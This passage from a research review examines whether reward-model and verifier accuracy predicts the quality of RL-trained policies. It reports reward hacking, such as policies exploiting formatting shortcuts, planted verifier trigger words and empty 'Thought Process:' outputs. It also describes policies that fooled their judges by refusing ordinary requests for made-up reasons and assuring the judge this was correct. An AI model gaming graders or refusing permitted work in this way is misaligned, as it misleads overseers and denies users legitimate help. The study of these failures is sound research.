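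Changing the gold reward had the largest effect. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in place of ArmoRM, the correlation with the smaller Llama policy's gain was 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy, whereas correlations in the main test did not exceed 0.4. This is partly because five of the 13 reward models belong to the same Skywork family as the gold reward, so they agree with it more and train policies that it scores highly. Without those five, the correlations are about 0.50 and 0.67, still higher than in the main test, but these are rough estimates from only eight reward models. How well accuracy predicts policy quality therefore depends heavily on whose preferences define quality, and a developer whose real goal is human approval can't tell in advance which of these results applies.

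### Using the measure to choose a reward model

Harm-aware accuracy takes little computation. It requires ten answers from the policy for each test prompt and a score for each answer, and developers can reuse the answers for every candidate reward model. The results support computing it on developers' own training prompts, with the policy they intend to train. It could then help narrow a long list of candidates, particularly if the policy has already been instruction-tuned, because harm-aware accuracy may be almost identical to ordinary accuracy for an untuned policy.

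This accuracy measure can't replace a trial run. It failed to identify the reward model that ruined two of the four policies, and because it uses the starting policy's average, it goes out of date as training raises that average. Its values also can't be compared across policies, because the same reward model scores higher with a stronger policy.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar limit for language models that grade answers against a list of written criteria. They used these graders to train Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial tasks, and measured how well each grader agreed with three stronger reference models. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference models about equally well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of roughly 0.76. Yet an 8-billion-parameter policy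 trained with Gemma was among the best, while one trained with Qwen3 8B was worse than before training. Agreement still helped identify very weak graders. Plesner and colleagues point out that agreement is measured on each criterion separately, whereas GRPO learns from how the combined rewards compare across several answers to one prompt.

### Partial credit for half-right answers

The same theory applies when a program, rather than a reward model, gives the reward. Suppose an answer must meet two requirements. A developer can give 0.5 for each one met, or 1 for meeting both and nothing otherwise. If only fully correct answers are useful, partial credit is a reward error, because it gives 0.5 to a useless answer.

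Shang and colleagues tested both schemes by adding two instructions to each UltraFeedback prompt and training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. In one pair, the easy instruction was to start with a verb and the hard one was to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The policy learned only the easier instruction with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. A second pair asked for exactly 13 numbers and for every word to be on a new line. The policy was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, and both schemes tended to work. The researchers saw similar patterns with a Llama and an OLMo policy.

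On the first pair, however, the all-or-nothing reward succeeded in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither instruction. Success depended on sampling enough fully correct answers early on, and it varied even with a fixed random seed, because of small differences in how the GPUs did the calculations. Partial credit also doesn't always cause a stall. With another pair of instructions of unequal difficulty, the policy learned both under partial credit and neither under the all-or-nothing reward.

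Other researchers have found benefits from partial credit, mainly early in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers to make rewards continuous where possible, since an all-or-nothing reward can leave the policy with no signal. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewarding a program for each test it passes with rewarding it only if it passes them all. Partial credit sped up early learning but hardly changed the final result. In one comparison, it raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 0.3 percentage points and lowered the share solved within 16 attempts by about 2 percentage points.

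A developer can also switch from one scheme to the other. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 100 steps with credit for each test passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. On problems that the model rarely solved at the start, it improved faster and more steadily than with the all-or-nothing reward alone. The early partial credit made complete solutions common enough to learn from, and the switch removed the reward for partial solutions.

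## Two judges with equal accuracy and opposite results

A generative reward model, or judge, writes out its reasons before its verdict, so developers can check both. *R-Align*, published in February 2026 by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company StepFun, argues that the reasons predict policy quality much better than the verdicts do. The argument starts from two public judges with almost the same accuracy:

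| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |

HelpSteer3 is a dataset in which expert annotators compared answers and explained their choices. The researchers split each RewardBench 2 question into pairs, so guessing would score 50% on all three tests.

Each judge then provided the reward for training the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. The judge compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from another model. The reward was 1 if the judge preferred the policy's answer and −1 if it didn't. Answers much longer than the fixed one also got −1, which limited the familiar shortcut of earning reward by writing more.

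The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy kept improving on tests of maths, science, coding and conversation, and its average score rose from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B as the judge, the policy's test scores collapsed during training. The published correlations imply that this policy's average was about 54.8, close to its starting point.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

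The researchers give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. Answer A sympathises and gives a few tips as a bulleted list. Answer B explains that the anxiety involves the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. A is better because it is kinder. The judge correctly picks A, but only because bullet points are easy to scan. The researchers use the term "spurious correctness" for a right verdict reached for the wrong reason.

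To measure it, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison, pick out the deciding factors in that explanation, and check whether the judge had named them. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, against 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The gap was similar on RewardBench 2 (36.7% against 20.1%) and wider on PPE (62.4% against 36.9%).

Their fidelity score counts a comparison only if both the verdict and the reasons pass:

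fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − rate of spurious correctness)

On HelpSteer3, this gives 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B, a gap of about 14 points, although the judges' accuracy differs by less than one point.

A judge with only two possible verdicts can easily be right by luck or by a shortcut. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast this with maths problems, where bad reasoning rarely produces the right number. They compared judges' critiques with human-written ones and found that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, even from leading models.

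### How training amplifies a harmless shortcut

Suppose the kinder answer is the only one with bullet points in 80% of test comparisons, and in the rest only the less kind answer has them. A judge that always picks the answer with bullet points is right 80% of the time. So is a judge that picks the kinder answer but makes a random mistake in one comparison out of five.

Each judge is now used to train a policy that uses bullet points in 20% of its replies. Half of the replies with bullet points are kind, and so are half of those without. The fixed answer has no bullet points, and it is kinder than the policy's unkind replies but less kind than its kind ones.

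- The bullet-point judge gives every bulleted reply 1 and every other reply −1, for an average of −0.6. Bulleted replies score 1.6 above the average, so training makes them more common. Kind and unkind replies get the same average reward, so kindness doesn't improve. By the end, nearly every reply has bullet points and the average reward is close to 1.
- The kindness judge gives kind replies an average of 0.6 and unkind ones −0.6. The policy becomes kinder, and its average reward rises from 0 to about 0.6.

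The worse judge therefore produces the larger rise in reward. Its shortcut barely lowered its accuracy on the test set, where kindness and bullet points usually went together, but the policy can produce bullet points without kindness.

In this example the policy only fails to become kinder. Its answers would get worse if the rewarded feature displaced something useful, for example if a length limit meant that adding a list left less room for sympathy. Once every reply has bullet points, the policy can't gain more reward from that shortcut, so a continuing decline requires either several shortcuts or one that the policy can keep exaggerating. The StepFun researchers infer from the judges' rates of spurious correctness that something like this happened. They did not trace which features the RRM-32B policy had learned to exaggerate.

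### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

R-Align is also the researchers' training method, which rewards a judge only when its verdict is right and its reasons match the reference. They used it to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as judges, trained other copies on verdicts alone, and used each judge to train the Qwen3-8B policy. The last two columns give the policy's average separately for the two conversation tests that language models grade, WildBench and Arena-Hard v2, and for the other six tests, most of which have checkable answers.

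| Judge | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Fidelity on RewardBench 2 | Policy average | WildBench and Arena-Hard | Other six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 82.7 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 63.0 | 56.5 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 89.2 | 66.1 | 57.6 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| 8B, verdicts and reasons | 89.8 | 70.3 | 59.7 | 74.4 | 54.8 |
| 14B, untrained | 87.9 | 70.2 | 59.1 | 67.4 | 56.4 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 88.1 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 72.0 | 55.1 |
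| 14B, verdicts and reasons | 92.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 76.4 | 56.8 |

Training the 8B judge on verdicts alone made it 6.5 points more accurate on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it scored half a point lower than the untrained judge's policy. That drop is small enough to be chance. Comparing the two trained 8B judges is more informative, because their accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points on all three benchmarks while their policies' scores differ by 2.1 points. At 14B, the judge trained on reasons was also clearly more accurate, so its better policy could be due to either that higher accuracy or another effect of training on reasons.

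The fidelity score doesn't always predict policy quality either. Training the 14B judge on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity on all three benchmarks, but the policy trained with it was slightly better than the one trained with the untrained judge.

Almost all of the advantage of supervising the judge's reasons over leaving the judge untrained comes from the two tests that language models grade. On the other six, the policy trained with the 8B R-Align judge had a lower average than the policy trained with the untrained judge, and lower than the 55.3 it started with.

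### How much depends on RRM-32B

Across seven judges, the six in the table plus RRM-32B, verdict accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy average, depending on the benchmark. For the fidelity score, it was 0.92 to 0.96. Leaving out RRM-32B changes the comparison considerably:

| Benchmark | Accuracy: all seven / without RRM-32B | Fidelity: all seven / without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
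| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 / 0.66 | 0.92 / 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.92 |

Fidelity still has the higher correlation on every benchmark, but six judges are too few to establish that it predicts better. The researchers also trained four of the six themselves.

RRM-32B differs from the others in its reasons, but it is also the only one of the seven not built on a Qwen3 model, the family the policy belongs to. So a mismatch like the one in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment might explain some of the collapse.

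Training with RRM-32B has also produced good policies elsewhere. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced it, reports that DPO on its labels raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on Arena-Hard from 18.3 to 55.4, compared with 51.9 for labels from GPT-4o. A policy trained with GRPO improved steadily on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. In that run, the judge compared the policy's answers with one another, so a stylistic habit they all shared couldn't help any of them win. In the StepFun experiment, the same habit could help the policy's answers beat the fixed answer every time. This difference may matter as much as the quality of the judge's reasons.

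### Who decides what the right reason is

For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro based its reference explanations on the annotators' own comments. For the other two benchmarks, the researchers told it which answer was better and asked it to explain why. PPE records only how users voted, so the explanations for PPE are guesses about their reasons. Some users may have chosen an answer because of its bullet points.

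When tested as a judge, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on every benchmark. On PPE its rate was 1.6%, although its verdicts there were less accurate than RRM-32B's. The fidelity score therefore partly measures how closely a judge's reasoning matches Gemini's. The researchers compared Gemini's checks with human ones on 53 examples and found good agreement (F1 score of 0.90). But the people also checked against Gemini's reference explanations, so the comparison doesn't test whether those explanations were right.

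Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), at Alibaba and Fudan University, found a similar pattern when they compared models' reasons with those of human annotators. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's match with human reasons was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters. Both models picked the right set, but o3-mini relied partly on a heading that labelled the adverts as within the limit, while o3 pointed out that the other set exceeded it.

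Training a judge on verdicts alone reduced its match with human reasons from 25% to 21%, while rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised it to 37%. Under verdict-only training, the share of reasons in which the judge praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The verdict-only judge raised a policy's creative writing score on Arena-Hard v2 from 41.1 to 62.0, and the judge trained with both rewards raised it to 69.1. The second judge was also more accurate on standard benchmarks, so its better reasons may not account for the whole difference. Rewarding reasons alone didn't work, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

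Models are much worse at checking reasons without a human explanation to compare them with. On 49 critiques that Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time by itself and up to 94% with a human critique for comparison. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 49% to as much as 86%. In *DUAL RM*, Liang, Wang and colleagues try to avoid needing human critiques by rewarding a judge's reasoning for its practical effect on answers rather than for being correct.

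### Whether the written reasons drive the verdict

The bullet-point explanation works only if the judge's written reason led to its verdict. A judge might choose the kinder answer because it is kind but write about its formatting, and the policy would still learn kindness. A judge could also learn to write approved reasons while still choosing by format. The reasons come before the verdict, so they can influence it, but they don't necessarily do so.

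In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested what influences judges by changing the labels on pairs of summaries while keeping the text the same. Some labels indicated, truthfully or falsely, whether a language model had written a summary, and others were meaningless badges. Both the judges' rankings and their explanations shifted with the labels, so a judge can cite the text as the reason for a verdict that something else influenced.

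Training a judge only on its verdicts may do little to connect them to its reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answers change when researchers cut its reasoning short. Training on final answers reliably increased this effect only on tasks where accuracy rose by over 50 points, far more than StepFun's judges gained. Researchers could test the bullet-point explanation directly by removing the formatting from the preferred answers and checking whether the verdicts change.

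### A closer replication, and a policy that fooled its judges

In the nearest replication, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale treated the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

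| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4B, developed its own reasoning | 85.1 | Failed to reach a high level |
| 14B, wrote no reasons | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |

Judges with nearly equal agreement again had opposite effects, depending on whether they had access to the gold judge's reasoning. But when Liu and colleagues read the successful policies' answers, they found that the policies were cheating by refusing ordinary requests for made-up reasons and adding text that assured the judge this was correct. This also fooled GPT-4.1, the grader for Arena-Hard v2, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% on that test's creative writing section, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

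A judge that learns another model's reasoning can therefore learn to miss the same flaws. In *R-Align*, the policies' gains over those trained with untrained judges were concentrated on tests that language models grade. That doesn't mean the policies exploited the graders, but human evaluators would need to confirm the gains.

### Judges that do better without writing reasons

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a contrary result for creative writing. It compares judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that gave only a verdict, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The verdict-only judges may have had an advantage because the gold judge that rated the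 policies also gave only verdicts and had the same kind of training. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

This result contradicts *R-Align* less than it seems to, because training rewarded the reasoning judges for correct verdicts without checking their reasons. The policy trained with one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a peak rating of 803, then fell to 501. At the same point in training, the policy trained with the untuned version of that judge was rated 542.

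*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a probe as the judge, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. A policy trained with a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.643 on science questions, against 0.594 for one trained with an 8-billion-parameter generative judge, and the probe took about a tenth of the judging time. GPT-4o graded the policies and had also labelled the probe's training data, which may have favoured the probe. The fidelity score can't assess a probe, because a probe writes no reasons to check.

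## Cases where accuracy did carry through

Accuracy has predicted policy quality more reliably on tasks with a clear test of success, such as opening a drawer or solving a maths problem. The scores come from a reward model in some of these tasks and, in others, from a verifier that checks each answer against a known correct one.

### Robots trained on video scores

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest positive results. Its reward models take a video of a robot attempting a task and score the robot's progress from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The paper measures their accuracy by the average distance between predicted and true scores.

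In one study, researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict progress on three simulated tasks, Lift, Can and Square, for which the simulator records the true progress. They saved several versions during training and measured the error of each, and of the original model, on held-out episodes. They also used each model to train a policy until the policy stopped improving. Across the three tasks, the correlation between model accuracy and policy performance was 0.83.

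The paper gives no number for its "multiple" versions, so the uncertainty is hard to judge. If there were 12 combinations of version and task, the 95% interval for the correlation would be about 0.49 to 0.95. The design also makes a strong correlation more likely, because the versions differ mainly in how long they had trained. Chen and colleagues varied accuracy in a similar way and reported the opposite result, but they judged their policies with other learned reward models, whereas the simulator measures directly whether the robot succeeded.

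Policies did much worse with a reward model fine-tuned to predict only success or failure than with one that predicted progress. But the simulator's own success-or-failure signal worked about as well as the learned progress scores, so the problem was in learning to predict success rather than in using success as a reward.

Lee and colleagues then trained policies on a real robot arm. The table shows the policies' success rates over 20 trials and each reward model's error on a benchmark of 2,831 real-robot episodes.

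| Source of reward | Average error | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | | 75% | 90% |

Training with the more accurate reward model produced the better policy on both tasks, though two reward models are too few to establish a trend. Gemini sometimes made large errors, such as giving 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it.

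RoboReward 8B also had an advantage because its training set included about 3,800 examples from the same type of arm. GPT-5 mini's overall error was slightly higher than RoboReward 8B's, at 0.691, but its error on episodes from that type of arm was clearly lower, at 0.530 against 0.770. Training a policy with GPT-5 mini as the reward model would help show whether a developer should trust the overall error or the error on the relevant type of arm.

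### Six reward models and personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. It has 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the person who asked it wanted to know. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that deliberately avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, but for meeting the user's criteria they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

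The researchers used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a Qwen2.5 policy with half a billion parameters, and then to train that policy with PPO. A larger Qwen model judged the results against each user's criteria. The paper concludes that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts policy quality, but the rank correlations are low:

| Accuracy measured on | Best-of-16 | PPO |
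|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Personalised questions from Chatbot Arena | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Personalised questions from PRISM | 0.09 | 0.14 |

With six reward models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.37 runs from about −0.6 to 0.9. The paper reports narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but their width depends on the number of questions, so they don't reduce the uncertainty from having so few reward models. The two comparison sets also test personalisation, so the experiment doesn't show that the benchmark predicts better than general benchmarks such as RewardBench 2.

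The paper reports a score of 0.92 to 0.93 on a ranking measure that gives most weight to the top places. A random ordering of the six models would average about 0.70, and an ordering that put the best model first and the rest at random would average 0.94. The high score therefore reflects the correct placing of one model, InternLM2-7B, which was the most accurate of the six and produced the best results both times.

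InternLM2-1.8B accounts for much of the weakness in the correlations. It was the least accurate reward model, at 54%, but it ranked second under both methods. Across the other five reward models, the correlations are 0.70 and 0.90. InternLM2-1.8B also trained the best OLMo policy in Shang and colleagues' experiment and ruined a Llama one, so its accuracy seems an especially poor guide to policy quality. The PPO runs also used no KL penalty, and two of the six policies ended up worse on average than the starting policy.

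### Five verifiers and one policy

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier compares the policy's final answer with an answer key or runs the policy's code against tests. The verifier may be a simple program or a language model that is given the correct answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. They cite one in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

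Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench*, a test of 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and a harder version made from answers on which leading models disagreed. They then used five verifiers to train Qwen2.5-3B Instruct with GRPO on a large set of maths problems, and tested the policies on three maths benchmarks.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | Numerical answers only | Harder version |
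|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 61.0% | 65.8% | 33.9% |
| math-verify (a rule-based program) | 67.0% | 85.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 83.2% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 95.2% | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 97.4% | 84.3% |

Using Qwen3-4B or gpt-oss-20b as the verifier produced significant gains. Yan and colleagues say that weaker verifiers "may even degrade" the policy, a more cautious claim than the review's. The 81% and 92% figures are the scores of two neighbouring models, so the experiment can't show where between them, if anywhere, a verifier becomes good enough.

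The table also shows how much accuracy depends on the questions. On the full test, math-verify is far behind Qwen3-1.7B, largely because it handles multiple-choice and written answers badly. On numerical answers it is slightly ahead, and on the harder version it beats Qwen3-4B.

In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues used verifiers to filter worked solutions, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on those that passed. Training on solutions approved by gpt-oss-20b gave consistently better results on three maths tests than training on those approved by Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, a verifier that scored 73% on VerifyBench.

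### Mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger

If a verifier's mistakes were random, 81% accuracy should be enough for some improvement. If the verifier accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, a right answer gets t − f more reward on average than a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi call this difference J. When J is positive, the policy moves towards right answers, though more slowly if J is small. When J is zero, the policy learns nothing useful, and when J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. If a share e of all verdicts is flipped at random, J equals 1 − 2e. Random flips weaken preference labels by the same factor.

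VerifyBench contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so J is twice the accuracy minus one. That gives 0.62 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.22 for Llama-3.2-3B Instruct. If their errors were random, both should have trained the policy in the right direction. If a verifier with a J of 0.62 made the policy worse, its errors probably followed a pattern, or it was less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark's.

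Gupta and Joshi argue that what matters most about an error is whether the policy can exploit it. The policy can exploit a false acceptance if it can readily produce what triggers it, such as a word or phrase. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues (2026), who planted such errors in the verifier for arithmetic problems. With a correct verifier, the policy solved 85.6% of problems on the first attempt. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", this fell to 0.6%. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of an answer, the policy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time gave too small an advantage for the policy to learn it. The damage depended on how much extra reward a trigger brought and how often the policy initially produced it.

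Policies have learned to exploit triggers that nobody planted. In one study the review covers, the judge tended to approve answers that began as if reasoning would follow, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". This is a more extreme version of the bullet-point example, because those outputs contained no answer.

Other errors give the policy nothing to exploit. One group trained a policy on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The faulty tests raised the training reward by about eight points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems. In another study, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered the final maths score of a Qwen2.5-7B policy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Tolerance varies between models, however, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the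 review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so they may understate how much verifier noise harms other models.

### Wrong answer keys

A verifier that compares answers perfectly still gives wrong rewards if its answer key is wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced a growing share of the correct answers to maths problems with wrong ones that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced. They then used GRPO to train the same model on the altered keys.

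Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, by an average of 1.5 points with 10% wrong and 9.8 points with all wrong. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The overall trend supports them, but the loss at 10% is small relative to the precision of their tests. MATH-500 has 500 problems, which gives a standard error of nearly two points for a single score of 80%, and one problem on the two AIME exams combined is worth 1.7 points. There could still be a harmless level of noise below 10%.

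When every answer key was wrong, the trained policy did slightly better than the untrained model on first attempts, but no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its final answer in the box that the verifier reads. With several attempts at each problem, the policy trained on wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

The policy learned the wrong answers easily because it already tended to give them, and its average reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct keys. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless classify these errors as unexploitable. Repeating a wrong answer earns reward on that question but doesn't teach the policy a way to earn reward on others. That may be why accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing.

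Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes made by real annotators. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in ordinary language with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. One researcher corrected each example and another checked the correction. Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. The policies trained on the corrected data were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate on a test set that had also been corrected.

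This experiment is close to a direct test of whether annotator accuracy carries through to the policy, because it changed only the quality of the labels and kept the questions and training method the same. Removing ten percentage points of wrong labels raised accuracy on the database task by roughly one to two points, similar to the gain of about one point in the maths experiment. An algorithm designed to compensate for noisy rewards didn't reliably recover the accuracy lost to wrong labels.

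### Why random rewards improved some models

These results seem to contradict *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which Qwen models improved when trained with worthless rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Training with wrong answer keys left the policy within 5% of one trained on correct keys.

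Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong answer keys from that experiment and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. After removing the keys that were right, they found a nine-point gap on MATH-500.

The mislabelled keys probably explain only part of the difference. In Zhu and Kang's results, the loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. Linear interpolation gives a loss of about eight points at 84%, still more than the earlier study found. Other differences in training or testing may account for the rest.

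Zhu and Kang replaced each correct answer with a random number, which made the policy worse than the untrained model. This does not repeat the earlier experiment with random rewards either. A random number almost never matches anything the policy writes, so nearly every answer earns zero. In the earlier experiment, about half of all answers earned the reward at random, whatever they contained.

A coin toss carries no information about which answers are right (J is zero), so the gain must come from something else. Researchers disagree about what:

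- Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the policy. They think it amplifies habits the model already has, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames test problems in Qwen's original training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect inside the model to layers that switch it from reasoning to recall.
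- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything and mainly changes how varied its answers are. It also finds gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

The evidence fits together better if the comparison is with a policy rewarded only for its format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve a lot on MATH-500 without learning new mathematics, so almost any reward looks useful when the comparison is with the untrained model. Correct answer keys add about another nine points. The gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME exam, which is newer than the model, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. A developer who tested only a Qwen model on an old benchmark could easily conclude that reward accuracy hardly matters.

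### How these conditions differ from the failures

The experiments where accuracy carried through compared very different levels of accuracy. Yan and colleagues' verifiers ranged from 61% to 95%, Zhu and Kang varied the share of wrong keys from none to all, and Lee and colleagues included a reward model with no task-specific training. The relationship between accuracy and policy quality might be much weaker among the better models alone, as in Malik and colleagues' PPO results.

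Accuracy in these cases was also measured on data closer to the training data. Lee and colleagues' simulated test episodes came from the same tasks as the training. Zhu and Kang's measure was closer still, because it was the share of wrong keys among the labels that produced the policy's rewards. By contrast, RewardBench 2 uses different prompts from those in Shang and colleagues' training runs, where higher accuracy on that benchmark went with worse OLMo policies.

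Objective outcomes help accuracy gains carry through because a policy can't raise its final score by appealing to a judge's tastes. They also make it easier to provide accurate rewards, since answers can be compared with a correct one. Without that correct answer, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on VerifyBench fell from 92% to 74%. But objective outcomes don't make up for a badly designed accuracy test, as Kim and colleagues found with RewardBench's maths section.

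Even in maths, a large gain in accuracy can have little effect if it removes mostly harmless errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a trained verifier, xVerify, that is far more accurate than math-verify but improved the resulting policy by only 0.8 points. Rule-based programs such as math-verify seldom accept wrong answers. They usually err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, which slows learning and can lower the final score but does not reward the policy for wrong answers.

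## How AI developers decide which stage to measure

A developer preparing a release needs one good policy, and every extra training run delays it. Frick and colleagues note that the long wait for results also limits how many improvements to the reward model a team can try. Developers' own reports show that teams worked within these limits in different ways. Most measured something at every stage, but they used different measurements to decide what to do next.

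### Four reports from 2020 to 2024

An OpenAI team measured all three stages in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Annotators agreed with the researchers' own labels 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so replacing the annotators would probably have gained little. The team trained each reward model from several random seeds and kept the one that was most accurate on held-out comparisons. Reward model accuracy also helped show whether more data or a larger model was worth the spending, since doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. To decide how far to optimise the policy against the reward model, the team asked people to compare summaries from policies trained to different degrees. Past a certain point, people liked the summaries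 less even though the reward model scored them higher.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). If both sides made independent errors at the same rate, each would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. The team spot-checked how well workers wrote in their conversations with the model, and didn't select them by agreement. It tracked the accuracy of reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It also split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored the policy's answers with the other. A growing gap between the two scores meant that the policy was exploiting faults in the reward model it was optimised against.

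To measure final policy quality, the team had crowd workers chat with two policies at once and pick the better reply. It converted their choices into Elo scores, a chess rating scale on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. The team also retrained the models roughly every week on fresh comparisons, so the crowd workers supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. Any preference they all shared would have raised the Elo scores along with the reward.

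Meta's team relied more on accuracy. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) argue that a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model, other things being equal. Their helpfulness reward model ranked about 63% of Meta's own held-out comparisons correctly. Its accuracy was 81% where annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 55% where they saw almost no difference. To choose between versions of the policy, the team first looked at the latest reward model's scores, which was quick and cheap, and reserved human evaluation for the major versions. The team was therefore choosing policies by the same kind of score that had trained them. As a safeguard, it also tracked the scores of a second reward model trained on public data, and checked the scores against human ratings of a sample of answers.

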